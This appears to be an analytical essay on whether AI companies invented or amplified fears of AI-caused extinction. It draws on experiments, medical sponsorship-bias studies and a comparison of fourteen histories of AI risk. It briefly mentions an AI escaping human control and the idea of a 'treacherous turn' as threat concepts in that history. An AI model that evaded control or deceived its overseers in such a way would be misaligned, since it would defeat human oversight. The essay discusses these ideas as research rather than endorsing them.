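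AI experts are more worried than superforecasters about extinction, but more hopeful than the public about AI's general effects. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that Portfolio cites, 56 per cent of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of American adults. If we treat experts as the group with more to gain from AI, a single rule that people with more to gain are more afraid doesn't explain both results.

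### What extinction headlines do to readers

Many critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

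Hoes and Gilardi gave participants five headlines with short introductions to read, except for a control group that read nothing. Some participants read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, some only about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and some only about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi took the items from real news and used ChatGPT to rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

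Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some differences will look real by chance, so they also calculated stricter significance levels that allow for this. The main effects of the extinction headlines were as follows:

| What readers rated | First result | Result in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28, significant | +0.25, significant |
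| AI's capability to cause present harms, 1 to 5 | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| How much present harms would matter, 1 to 10 | −0.42, just short of significant after correction | +0.11, not significant |
| How likely present harms are, 1 to 10 | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

Extinction headlines made readers think AI was somewhat more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. When Hoes and Gilardi used a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the effect was no longer significant after correction. The only result that favours the critics is a fall of 0.42 in readers' ratings of how much present harms would matter, and it did not reappear when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test. In every group of the third experiment, readers thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than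 existential ones, and more likely to do so.

So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people stop caring about bias or deepfakes. But people can worry about several risks at once, and critics are often talking about things that are more limited, such as front-page space, ministers' time and research funding. A minister who spends the day at a summit on extinction can't also spend it on hiring software. The participants also answered right after reading five headlines, so we may learn little from their answers about the effects of years of coverage.

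### Do warnings make AI look like a better product?

The amplification claim needs evidence that warnings help the company that gives them. The higher ratings for AI's capability to cause disaster are slight evidence of this, since a product that could cause disaster sounds powerful. But Hoes and Gilardi did not ask participants whether they would buy anything, and participants who think AI can cause a catastrophe may want it less. In the second experiment, they also measured how powerful participants thought AI was and whether participants supported rules for it, but the article's main text doesn't give those results.

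The missing experiment is easy to design. All participants would read the same description of a new AI model. One group would also read a warning of extinction from the company's chief executive, a second would read the same warning from a professor with no shares in the company, and a third would read no warning. Participants would then rate the model's ability, say what they would pay for it, invest a small sum of real money and choose among possible laws. If warnings are good advertising, people who read the chief executive's warning should pay or invest more than those who read none. If they also support much stricter laws, the company may lose more than it gains. Comparing the chief executive's warning with the professor's would show whether any benefit comes from the company's candour or merely from the subject.

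Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that years of extinction warnings have not produced lasting public pressure for AI regulation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found nearer subjects, such as jobs, relationships and mental health, more promising than extinction. They work for campaigning organisations that want the public to act, so they had good reason to look for a message that works.

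Extinction would therefore have been a poor subject for a company that wanted to frighten the public into demanding regulation. The findings do not rule out the theory that companies use fear to impress investors.

Opinion polls can't settle whether AI companies shaped concern about extinction. About two-thirds of Americans saw at least some real risk that AI could destroy humanity in a poll taken after the warnings of September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Without a matching poll from August, we can't tell how many of them the warnings persuaded. Who is asked matters even more. When the organisers of a Harvard event asked their audience a version of AI Impacts' question before it started, the average answer was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' average in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before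 and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of this to the kind of person who attends such an event.

### The distraction argument, step by step

The most prominent version of the argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms appeared in a 2023 *Nature* editorial, which told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that it also called such talk "fearmongering". Newspaper articles rarely explain how the distraction is supposed to work, so Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) did so in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They identified four supposed effects of extinction talk and asked whether each one happens, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms.

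Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. Talk of extinction is supposed to attract investment, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that it caused this increase. They think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both the funding and the fear, since it impressed investors and also sped up AI development, which alarmed people.

Critics also say that extinction talk lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves. Executives are prominent in that debate, but money and access gave tobacco and energy executives plenty of influence even while they played down risks.

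Swoboda and colleagues are less convincing on whether companies steer discussion towards future dangers. They point out that Google's chief executive publicly called biased images from its Gemini model unacceptable in 2024, and that former OpenAI employees accused the company of using contracts to stop staff from reporting risks. Two incidents aren't enough to establish what companies usually talk about. That would require a count of their speeches and posts by subject.

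The last supposed effect is on lawmakers. California's governor signed bills against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the one about AI catastrophes, while President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These actions are hard to explain if fear of extinction had kept politicians from dealing with other harms. Swoboda and colleagues concede that the British government's 2023 summit emphasised extinction, but consider that reasonable for an international meeting. They also accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing prejudice from training data may do little to prevent an AI from escaping control, so people who fear different harms will want to spend money differently.

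Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the danger of extinction, so he has an interest in the conclusion. But people with an interest in the distraction argument have supported it too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that present problems deserved everyone's full attention, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, also criticised the focus on doomsday at the time of the British summit. If an argument is suspect because it suits an AI company, critics of the industry would have to give up the distraction argument as well.

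### Who put extinction in the news

Counts of news coverage can show whom journalists listen to, but only for the years they include. The Reuters Institute at Oxford studied British media coverage of AI in 2018, about four years before ChatGPT's release, so its results can't show who spread later warnings.

Hoes and Gilardi write that the dispute between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms became more prominent after that release. They also observe that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes, citing a 2023 study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins. A headline count can show that alarm was common, but not whether it came from executives, professors or newspaper editors.

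Extinction stories would be expected to coincide with product launches whether companies use fear to sell or people are honestly alarmed by what AI can do. Companies using fear to sell would issue warnings when they had a new product, and people who were honestly alarmed would be most alarmed just after seeing one. Comparing launches of similarly capable models, some with warnings from the company and some without, would therefore be more useful than comparing the dates of stories and launches. If extinction stories increase only after the launches with warnings, the companies are probably driving the coverage. If they increase equally after both kinds of launch, the models themselves are probably driving it.

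Such a count would have to record who first raised the danger in each story, and whether that person was a current employee of an AI company, a former one or neither. The September 2026 stories, for example, began with a man who had just resigned and was accusing his former employer. Classifying him as an industry source would make the coverage look like company publicity, while classifying him as a critic would hide the fact that Hubinger, who still worked at the company, helped to spread the story. Reporters also call executives because they run the companies and are easy to reach, so even a very high share of industry sources wouldn't show that anyone had planned the alarm.

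## Who writes the history of AI risk, and with what ties

Reporters can get a quick history of the fear of AI from an investor, a company founder, a safety researcher or a critic of the industry. Most of these people have money, a career or a reputation at stake. The claim that AI companies rewrote this history holds only if people with industry ties get it wrong in ways that help them, and do so more often than people without such ties.

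### What sponsorship does to drug research

Nobody has measured this for histories of AI, but medical researchers have measured something similar. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), from an international network that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers that had compared studies sponsored by the maker of a drug or device with studies that weren't. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* (2020) covered guidelines, committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews, which are closer to history writing, and compared those whose authors had financial ties to a product with those whose authors didn't.

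Both reviews give risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 of every 100 independent studies favour a product, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones do. The confidence interval is the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, and if it includes 1, there may be no difference.

| What the reviewers compared | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Studies finding that the product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
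| Studies with favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| Studies with favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Studies whose conclusions agreed with their own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |
| Opinion pieces recommending the product | 2.62 | 0.91–7.55 |
| Narrative reviews recommending it | 1.20 | 0.97–1.49 |
| Guidelines, committee reports, opinion pieces and reviews together | 1.26 | 1.09–1.44 |

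By the standard checks, the sponsored studies' methods were as good as those of other studies, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. The bias came from something the checks don't cover, possibly the choice of what to compare a drug with or which results to publish. A history can be biased in the same way if it gets every date right but leaves out inconvenient people.

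Authors can also report the facts fairly but draw biased conclusions from them. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a review of animal experiments on cholesterol-lowering drugs, found that independent studies reported larger benefits than industry-sponsored ones. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions in the drug's favour, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones. Anyone checking a history of AI should therefore check its conclusions separately from its facts.

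The size of the stake seems to matter as well. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92 per cent of heavily cited trials funded by industry alone favoured the sponsor, compared with 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. The interest need not be financial. The 2020 Cochrane review includes a study of 12 breast cancer screening guidelines, in which those that radiologists helped write were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening. The difference could easily be chance in so small a sample. AI safety researchers are in a similar position to the radiologists, because their field grows when people are alarmed.

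The comparison with medicine has limits. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that researchers can measure the effects of sponsorship because most trial reports declare their funding and trials within a field resemble one another. Histories of AI have neither advantage. A drug company also has an interest in favourable results, while a stake in AI can push someone towards reassurance if they fear regulation, or towards alarm if they market themselves as careful. Even in medicine, Cochrane warns that in 15 of the 21 studies in its 2020 review, the documents compared may have differed in more than their authors' ties.

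### A procedure for checking histories

A fair test of the rewriting claim would have five steps:

1. Choose the accounts by a rule fixed in advance, for example everything published in a given year that says where the fear of AI came from and that turns up under the same search terms.
2. Have one person record each author's ties at the time of writing (employment, shares, funding and privileged access to a company) and write down which distortion each tie would predict.
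3. Have a second person, who doesn't know who the authors are, record the earliest source each account names, the motives it gives people, and whether it states the author's ties.
4. Compare the accounts with dated texts, and sort the errors into false statements and omissions, noting whom each one helps.
5. Compare the errors of authors who have ties with the errors of those who don't.

The second step prevents a critic from deciding afterwards that an investor's investments required whatever he said. The last step would require about 130 accounts from authors with ties and 130 from authors without them, if 76 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second favoured the industry. That is the difference Cochrane found for drugs, and samples of this size would give a researcher an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual significance level.

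The fourteen accounts discussed here can show what sorts of distortion occur, but not how common each sort is. There are far too few of them, and they are well-known or recent examples, not a random sample.

### Investors and the moral panic

Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on June 6, 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, describes it as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words by the co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. That March, the firm had led a $150 million investment in the chatbot company Character.AI. Andreessen told a podcast that he wrote the manifesto because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*.

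Andreessen traces the fear of murderous machines to the myth of Prometheus, *Frankenstein* and the *Terminator* films, rather than to AI companies. He says that every important technology has set off a moral panic and that the current one isn't the first about AI. He divides the people who want regulation into "Baptists", who believe in the cause, and "Bootleggers", who profit from it, after the two groups that gained from the American ban on alcohol. Anyone who takes a salary or grant to spread AI panic, he writes, is "probably a Bootlegger". He also calls the movement a cult and compares it with Christian sects that expected the end of the world. He suggests that researchers who build AI and also warn about it are confessing guilt as a way to claim credit for something momentous.

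Andreessen's rule should also cast suspicion on investors who gain when people aren't worried about AI, but he doesn't apply it to them there. He also writes that "AI safety" was the term of people who feared extinction, and that people worried about hate speech and misinformation had recently replaced it with "AI alignment". This is wrong, because Yudkowsky's institute was using "alignment" for the problem of controlling a superintelligence by 2014, and Burden and colleagues use it that way throughout their history of the field. It is the kind of mistake to expect if the rewriting claim is true, since it helps Andreessen's argument by letting him present alignment research as a successor to the censorship he objects to on social media.

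Andreessen's history of moral panics relies on Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old newspaper clippings about the dangers of new things. Its article on Norbert Wiener, apparently from 2023, describes an essay on the machine age that The New York Times asked him to write in 1949. The newspaper turned down his first two drafts and asked him to combine them, but he declined. In the second draft, which survives, Wiener warned that machines would do what people ask and not what they ought to ask. He closed by saying that people could be humble and live well with machines "or we can be arrogant and die".

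The article presents Wiener as a prophet whose predictions failed, as it says Butler's had. But Wiener mostly gave conditional warnings. He said what would happen if people handed decisions to machines they couldn't correct in time, and he expected the brain to stay ahead for a long while. Nothing that has happened since refutes that. In October 2026 a reader could as easily draw the conclusion of a commenter under the article, who thought that so long a record of worry suggested the worry was well grounded. (The age of an idea supports neither of them.)

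Louis Anslow, who writes the Pessimists Archive newsletter, is also a fellow of an American think tank that promotes new technology. The project's website says that organisations support it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress", and Pessimists Archive describes looking back at old fears as the best antidote to new ones. Anslow's article on Wiener doesn't disclose this. It does report that Wiener's main opponent, Arthur Samuel, worked for IBM, a fact that a propagandist could have left out.

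The moral-panic version also has supporters with no obvious investment to protect. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) treats the fear of AI as the latest in a series of fears that includes nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming. It finds no widespread fear of this kind before the First World War. In the 1860s British intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public hardly noticed. The fear that technology would end civilisation became popular only after people had seen trucks and machine guns used in an industrial war. This theory about audiences fits the old texts well, since Butler's letter and Good's lecture reached very few people. It also suggests that today's alarm could have arisen without companies or risk thinkers, because a society used to expecting the end of the world adopts whichever version is most plausible at the time. The article adds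 that each prediction still has to be judged on its own reasoning.

Two other well-known sceptics talk mainly about how companies use extinction fears in lobbying, and less about the history of those fears. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would give them control of the industry. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of the same strategy. Both had an interest in lighter rules, LeCun through an employer that gave its models away and Sacks through his investment firm. LeCun has since left Meta to start his own company and hasn't changed his mind, so his old salary probably doesn't explain his opinion.

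### Critics of the industry

Writing after Coxon's resignation, the British magazine Prospect starts the history with *Frankenstein*, Butler and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which factory-made workers wipe out humanity. It doesn't start with the companies or treat the history purely as a story about money. It then makes the amplification claim, accusing the technology industry of exploiting this tradition to set the terms of debate, helped by journalists who assume that the people making the technology must know best.

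Prospect and Andreessen both trace the fear of AI from nineteenth-century novels to *Terminator*, leaving Turing, Wiener and Good out of that history. Kayser-Bril, who compares AI firms with cigarette makers, also traces its images to films. The omission makes the fear look like a story people absorbed from fiction, when mathematicians who worked on computing had argued for it in lectures and journals. An investor and two critics of investors all left out the same people, so a stake in AI companies can't be the whole explanation, and novels may be easier to remember than lectures.

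Academic critics make mistakes too. For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, and at least two of the three read each one. They found many bold claims with little support, and little attention to the companies' power. But in their introduction, they list Musk, Thiel, Andreessen and Altman among "proponents" of existential risk who come from longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is among the most important things people can do. They also say that ties between Thiel, Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped bring the subject to the centre of American policy.

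Andreessen had called the idea of AI deciding to kill people a category error and its believers a cult. Thiel has cast Yudkowsky as a possible Antichrist, and Vance has suspected the companies of wanting regulation that suits them. So Bareis and colleagues counted some of the movement's loudest opponents as part of it. This mistake makes the movement look richer and closer to power than it is, which helps their case that the movement distracts politicians from real harms. They work at universities, and no one has pointed to a stake they hold in an AI company. They did not give the political history the careful double reading they gave the 81 papers, and their error is at least as large as Andreessen's.

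Émile Torres once wrote in support of the movement and later became one of its harshest critics. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres traced its ideas to a group of older ideologies, including transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to surpass their biological limits. Torres's *Human Extinction* (2023) is a history of the idea that humanity might die out, covering centuries of Western philosophy and science. That scope suggests Torres is not trying to blame the companies for everything.

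Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) is probably the best-known critical book about OpenAI. The company let her into its office in 2019 for a magazine profile, disliked the result, and later declined to cooperate with the book. She describes belief in superhuman AI, whether hopeful or fearful, as a kind of ideology that justifies giving enormous power to a few firms. Losing access seems to have made her more critical of the company, but she has still said in interviews that some of the people she met were genuinely frightened.

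### What the founders say

Altman has acknowledged other people's influence, whereas a founder rewriting history to claim the concern for his company should name himself as its source or trace it from Turing to himself. In his blog post of February 2015, Altman recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In the second part, he thanked several people for reading drafts, among them Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running Yudkowsky's institute. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in general AI, had helped DeepMind find funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

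Altman may have enjoyed complimenting Yudkowsky, who had spent years trying to stop what OpenAI was doing and would not have welcomed the praise. But Altman's account matches the records about DeepMind's first investor, and it places the source of the concern outside the companies.

Musk usually says he helped start OpenAI because Larry Page, a founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for preferring people to machines. The story presents Musk as a defender of humanity, which suits someone who sued OpenAI and runs a rival to it. It explains why he wanted another laboratory, but not where his fear of AI came from. He had publicly recommended Bostrom's book in August 2014, before OpenAI was founded.

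*The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, credits Yudkowsky with introducing the company's founders to Thiel, which puts the risk thinkers before the company. Mallaby reports this even though he interviewed Demis Hassabis at length, and that much access might tempt an author to credit his subject with starting everything.

The closest thing to a rewriting of this history comes from Anthropic. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told WIRED in March 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism and thought the term a bit outdated. She is married to Karnofsky, who helped lead the movement for years, and two of the movement's largest donors were among Anthropic's first investors. The company had good reasons to distance itself from effective altruism, which had been embarrassed by the fraud of its donor Sam Bankman-Fried and had little support in the new American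 administration. Amodei was also answering a question about the term, not about the history of extinction concerns. But if her answer was a distortion, it hides Anthropic's debt to people outside the company, and so makes the claim that AI companies invented these concerns look more plausible than it is.

### Safety researchers and the case for continuity

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of AI researchers, wrote *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* after people told her, sometimes condescendingly, that it was. Her evidence is a year-by-year account of her own experience. In 2008 she was trying to decide what to do with her life, so she wrote to Yudkowsky for a better explanation of why he worried about AI. In 2009 she stayed for a few months with people who shared his worry and argued with them, still not very convinced. She counted about twenty of them in the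 southern San Francisco Bay Area. DeepMind appears in her chronology in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

Her post is testimony from someone with a career in the field, so it's fair to ask how much of it readers can check. The main dates are right. The detail about twenty people is useful because a writer who wanted to make the movement look important would have chosen a bigger number. She also names her employers, including MIRI, where she worked for a time, and says that nearly everyone in her household in 2020 worked on AI risk. Of the writers with ties discussed here, she gives about the fullest account of her own.

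Two readers replied with the same objection. One wrote that the idea was obviously not "invented" to promote products, but couldn't immediately say it wasn't being "used" for that. The other argued that an executive who talks about superintelligence can hardly avoid the risks, and that warnings have the advantage of not sounding self-serving while implying that the product will be worth the investment. This reader added that very few chief executives would talk this way if it only hurt the industry, yet the leaders of the three best-known laboratories all do.

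The commenter allows for other explanations. People who expect AI to matter enormously are more likely to found AI companies, and talking about safety helps those companies recruit staff who care about it. The test about chief executives also gives a mixed result across the wider industry, because most heads of the richest technology companies dismissed the danger or avoided the subject. But the commenter's main point is right. Grace refutes the claim that AI companies invented extinction concerns, but her chronology doesn't rebut the claim that they amplified them, which she hadn't set out to address.

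Burden and colleagues tell a more academic version, in which a field matures "from pure speculation into a rigorous, academic discipline". They credit Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion but date it to his 1965 article, six years after the lecture. They leave out Wiener altogether. Their chapter ends by saying that only hundreds of people work on the problem and that it needs many more, which is the sort of recommendation one would expect from people who work on it. They are fair to doubters, though. They quote Martin Rees's dismissal of the singularity's prophets and call his scepticism reasonable. (Rees is also one of the book's editors.)

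| Account | Author's ties | Ties stated? | Source of the fear | Against the older texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser, 2012 | Ran Yudkowsky's institute | Not in the timeline | Writers and scientists since 1863 | Overstates Butler, omits Wiener |
| Burden and colleagues, 2023 | Careers in AI risk | Not in the chapter's text | Turing and Good, then Yudkowsky and Bostrom | Dates Good too late, omits Wiener |
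| Grace | MIRI, then AI Impacts | Yes | A small circle around Yudkowsky | Agrees |
| Andreessen, 2023 | AI investments | Evident from his firm's site | Myth, fiction and a cult | Misdates the word "alignment" |
| Pessimists Archive, about 2023 | Pro-technology supporters | On another page | Butler, then Wiener | Treats a warning as a failed forecast |
| LeCun, 2023 | Meta | Well known | Gives none; blames lobbying for its use | Nothing to check |
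| Sacks, 2025 | Venture capital, White House | Not in the post | Gives none; blames Anthropic for its use | Nothing to check |
| Altman, 2015 and 2023 | OpenAI | Well known | Bostrom and Yudkowsky | Agrees |
| Musk, repeatedly | OpenAI, then xAI | Well known | A quarrel with Page, as the reason for OpenAI | Leaves out what he had read |
| Mallaby, 2026 | Access to Hassabis | Yes | Yudkowsky's circle, before DeepMind | Agrees |
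| Torres, 2023 | Formerly in the movement | Yes | Centuries of thought about extinction | Agrees |
| Hao, 2025 | Access, then none | Yes | An ideology that OpenAI's people shared | Agrees that they meant it |
| Bareis and colleagues, 2026 | Universities | Yes | Longtermists and rich investors | Puts opponents among the believers |
| Prospect, 2026 | None known | Nothing to state | Shelley, Butler and Čapek, exploited by the industry | Skips the scientists |

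None of the fourteen accounts says that an AI company originated the fear of extinction from AI, although several of the writers would have welcomed that conclusion. What the writers emphasize partly matches their ties. Andreessen writes about panic, the safety researchers about continuity, and most of the critics about power. The founders are the exception, because they mainly credit other people.

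The errors are much less closely linked to the writers' ties. Andreessen's mistake about alignment favours his business, but Bareis and his colleagues, who had no business to protect, made a mistake just as convenient for their argument. These cases suggest that people distort the history to fit what they already believe, and that money is only one influence on those beliefs.

### The line from Butler to Good

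The usual list of early warnings deserves the most suspicion, because people inside the risk movement compiled it. Muehlhauser posted *AI Risk & Opportunity* in March 2012 while he ran the institute that depended on people taking the danger seriously. He later moved to Open Philanthropy, the institute's biggest named donor, and wrote *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* there. These are the two works that quote Good's 1959 sentence about "the extermination of the human race", the oldest full statement of the concern, so both sources for it come from the same person.

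That is uncomfortable, but it doesn't support the claim that AI companies invented extinction concerns. IBM issued Good's lecture as a numbered report, so anyone with access to a library that holds it can check the quotation. Good's 1970 article and Vinge's 1993 paper also mention extinction. If Muehlhauser had misquoted the lecture, which nobody has suggested, the earliest securely dated mention would move from 1959 to 1970, still forty years before DeepMind was founded.

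He describes his timeline as an incomplete list of significant new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, up to 1993. It has thirteen entries. Good is the main author of three, and four draw on plays or novels. A list like this makes a tradition look broader than it was, because a few people and several storytellers account for most of the entries.

The headings exaggerate more than the quotations do. Muehlhauser files Butler's letter under "existential risk to humanity", though Butler expected people to live on as the machines' well-kept animals. He finds a "treacherous turn" in a 1977 novel and "perverse instantiation" in a 1947 story. Both phrases come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which hadn't appeared yet. These labels make earlier writers look like forerunners of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whether or not they had the same worries. The slant suits Muehlhauser's interest, because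 it makes his institute's cause look older and more respectable.

His reasons for making the list suggest the opposite. When Wei Dai, another member of the forum, asked whether it had been worth the time, he answered that history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and show how often people reach such conclusions independently. The movement credited Yudkowsky with a great deal, so it was slightly awkward for the director of Yudkowsky's own institute to publish a list that credits many of his ideas to a British statistician who had them decades earlier.

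Dmytry, the reader who called the list cherry-picked, explained the lack of early critics by saying that nobody bothers to criticise an idea before it becomes popular, just as nobody criticised God before there were believers. It's a good argument, but Samuel had criticised Wiener's version of the idea in 1960. Muehlhauser missed both men, so he left out Wiener, one of the best sources for his own case, as well as Samuel, who opposed it.

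Wiener's absence is the clearest sign that nobody designed the list as propaganda. He came up only in the comments, on the day of the post, when Muehlhauser quoted a 1974 paper by Versenyi about Wiener's problem of the intelligent slave. Wiener was more famous than Good and published in a better-known journal. Anyone trying to give the fear of AI a respectable history would have wanted to include him. Pessimists Archive, which had the opposite aim, found his unpublished essay.

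The early authors chose Butler themselves, and the movement's later compilers repeated that choice. Turing referred his listeners to *Erewhon* in 1951, and Wiener opened his 1959 lecture with Butler's prediction.

### Did the later authors read the earlier ones?

A timeline shows the order in which texts appeared, but not whether later writers had read the earlier ones. Muehlhauser wrote that the ideas grew as they "passed from mind to mind", and also that he wanted to learn how often people arrived at them independently. Distinguishing influence from independent discovery requires citations, shared acquaintances or an author's own statement.

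Some of the links are well documented. Butler influenced Turing and Wiener at least enough for both to name him. Good worked with Turing during the war. Vinge drew heavily on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, as Burden and colleagues note. Yudkowsky has written that a book by Vinge converted him when he was sixteen. Altman and Musk both recommended Bostrom, and Altman also credited Yudkowsky. These links form a path from Good, Turing's colleague, to the founders of OpenAI, and each step brought the idea closer to the companies.

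Wiener seems to have had little direct influence on Yudkowsky's circle, which apparently worked out, without much help from him, the problem of machines that follow instructions too literally. Muehlhauser said he had searched the old literature and found no good ideas he hadn't already met elsewhere. Later writers had either passed those ideas on or thought of them again.

Part of the record was also private. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others developed many of their arguments on the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991. Muehlhauser believed that its members had agreed to keep everything before 1998 confidential. Wei Dai then noticed that a public archive already included messages from 1996 and 1997, and posted a copy that search engines could find. Messages from the list's first five years or so are the most likely to show who took which ideas from whom.

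AI companies did not invent the idea, whether it passed from one thinker to the next or arose several times independently. The distinction matters when the number of people on the list is treated as evidence for the idea. If Good persuaded Vinge and Vinge persuaded Yudkowsky, their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate discoveries would be. Wiener and Good are a better example of independent agreement than most of the later names, because they lectured in the same year and argued differently, Wiener from the speed of machines and Good from machines that design better machines.

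### Who pays for the coverage

AI companies own or pay some of the platforms and publications where people argue about this history. Musk's AI company bought X in March 2025, so Coxon published his accusation on a site owned by a competitor of both his former employers. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, and said the hosts would keep editorial control. OpenAI also pays publishers such as News Corp, Axel Springer and Vox Media to use their articles, and in 2025 it began paying for Axios to open newsrooms in four more American cities. The New York Times, by contrast, is suing OpenAI.

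Donors who worry about AI also fund journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose backers have included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, places reporters in established newsrooms. It says its donors have no influence on what the reporters write. Future Perfect, a section of Vox, has received money from the foundation of an early investor in Anthropic. Vox's owner also sells articles to OpenAI, so Future Perfect's stories about AI can carry a disclosure for each company.

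These disclosures help readers, but they don't show how much a tie affected the work. A promise of independence doesn't show that either, since a dishonest newsroom would make the same promise as an honest one. Some ties are also too remote to matter. For example, Andreessen's firm is a major investor in Substack, which hosts Grace's newsletter, yet she used the newsletter to publish a history that contradicts a view Andreessen shares about the motives of AI researchers.

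A better test would compare an outlet's coverage before and after it signed a contract with an AI company, using outlets without contracts to control for changes in the news. Axios, which receives money from OpenAI, would be a good place to start. In September 2026 it gave Coxon's charge against OpenAI as much prominence as any newsroom did, and ran it alongside the suggestion that Anthropic's part in the affair was fear marketing. That story alone can't show what the contract did, because nobody knows what Axios would have published without it.
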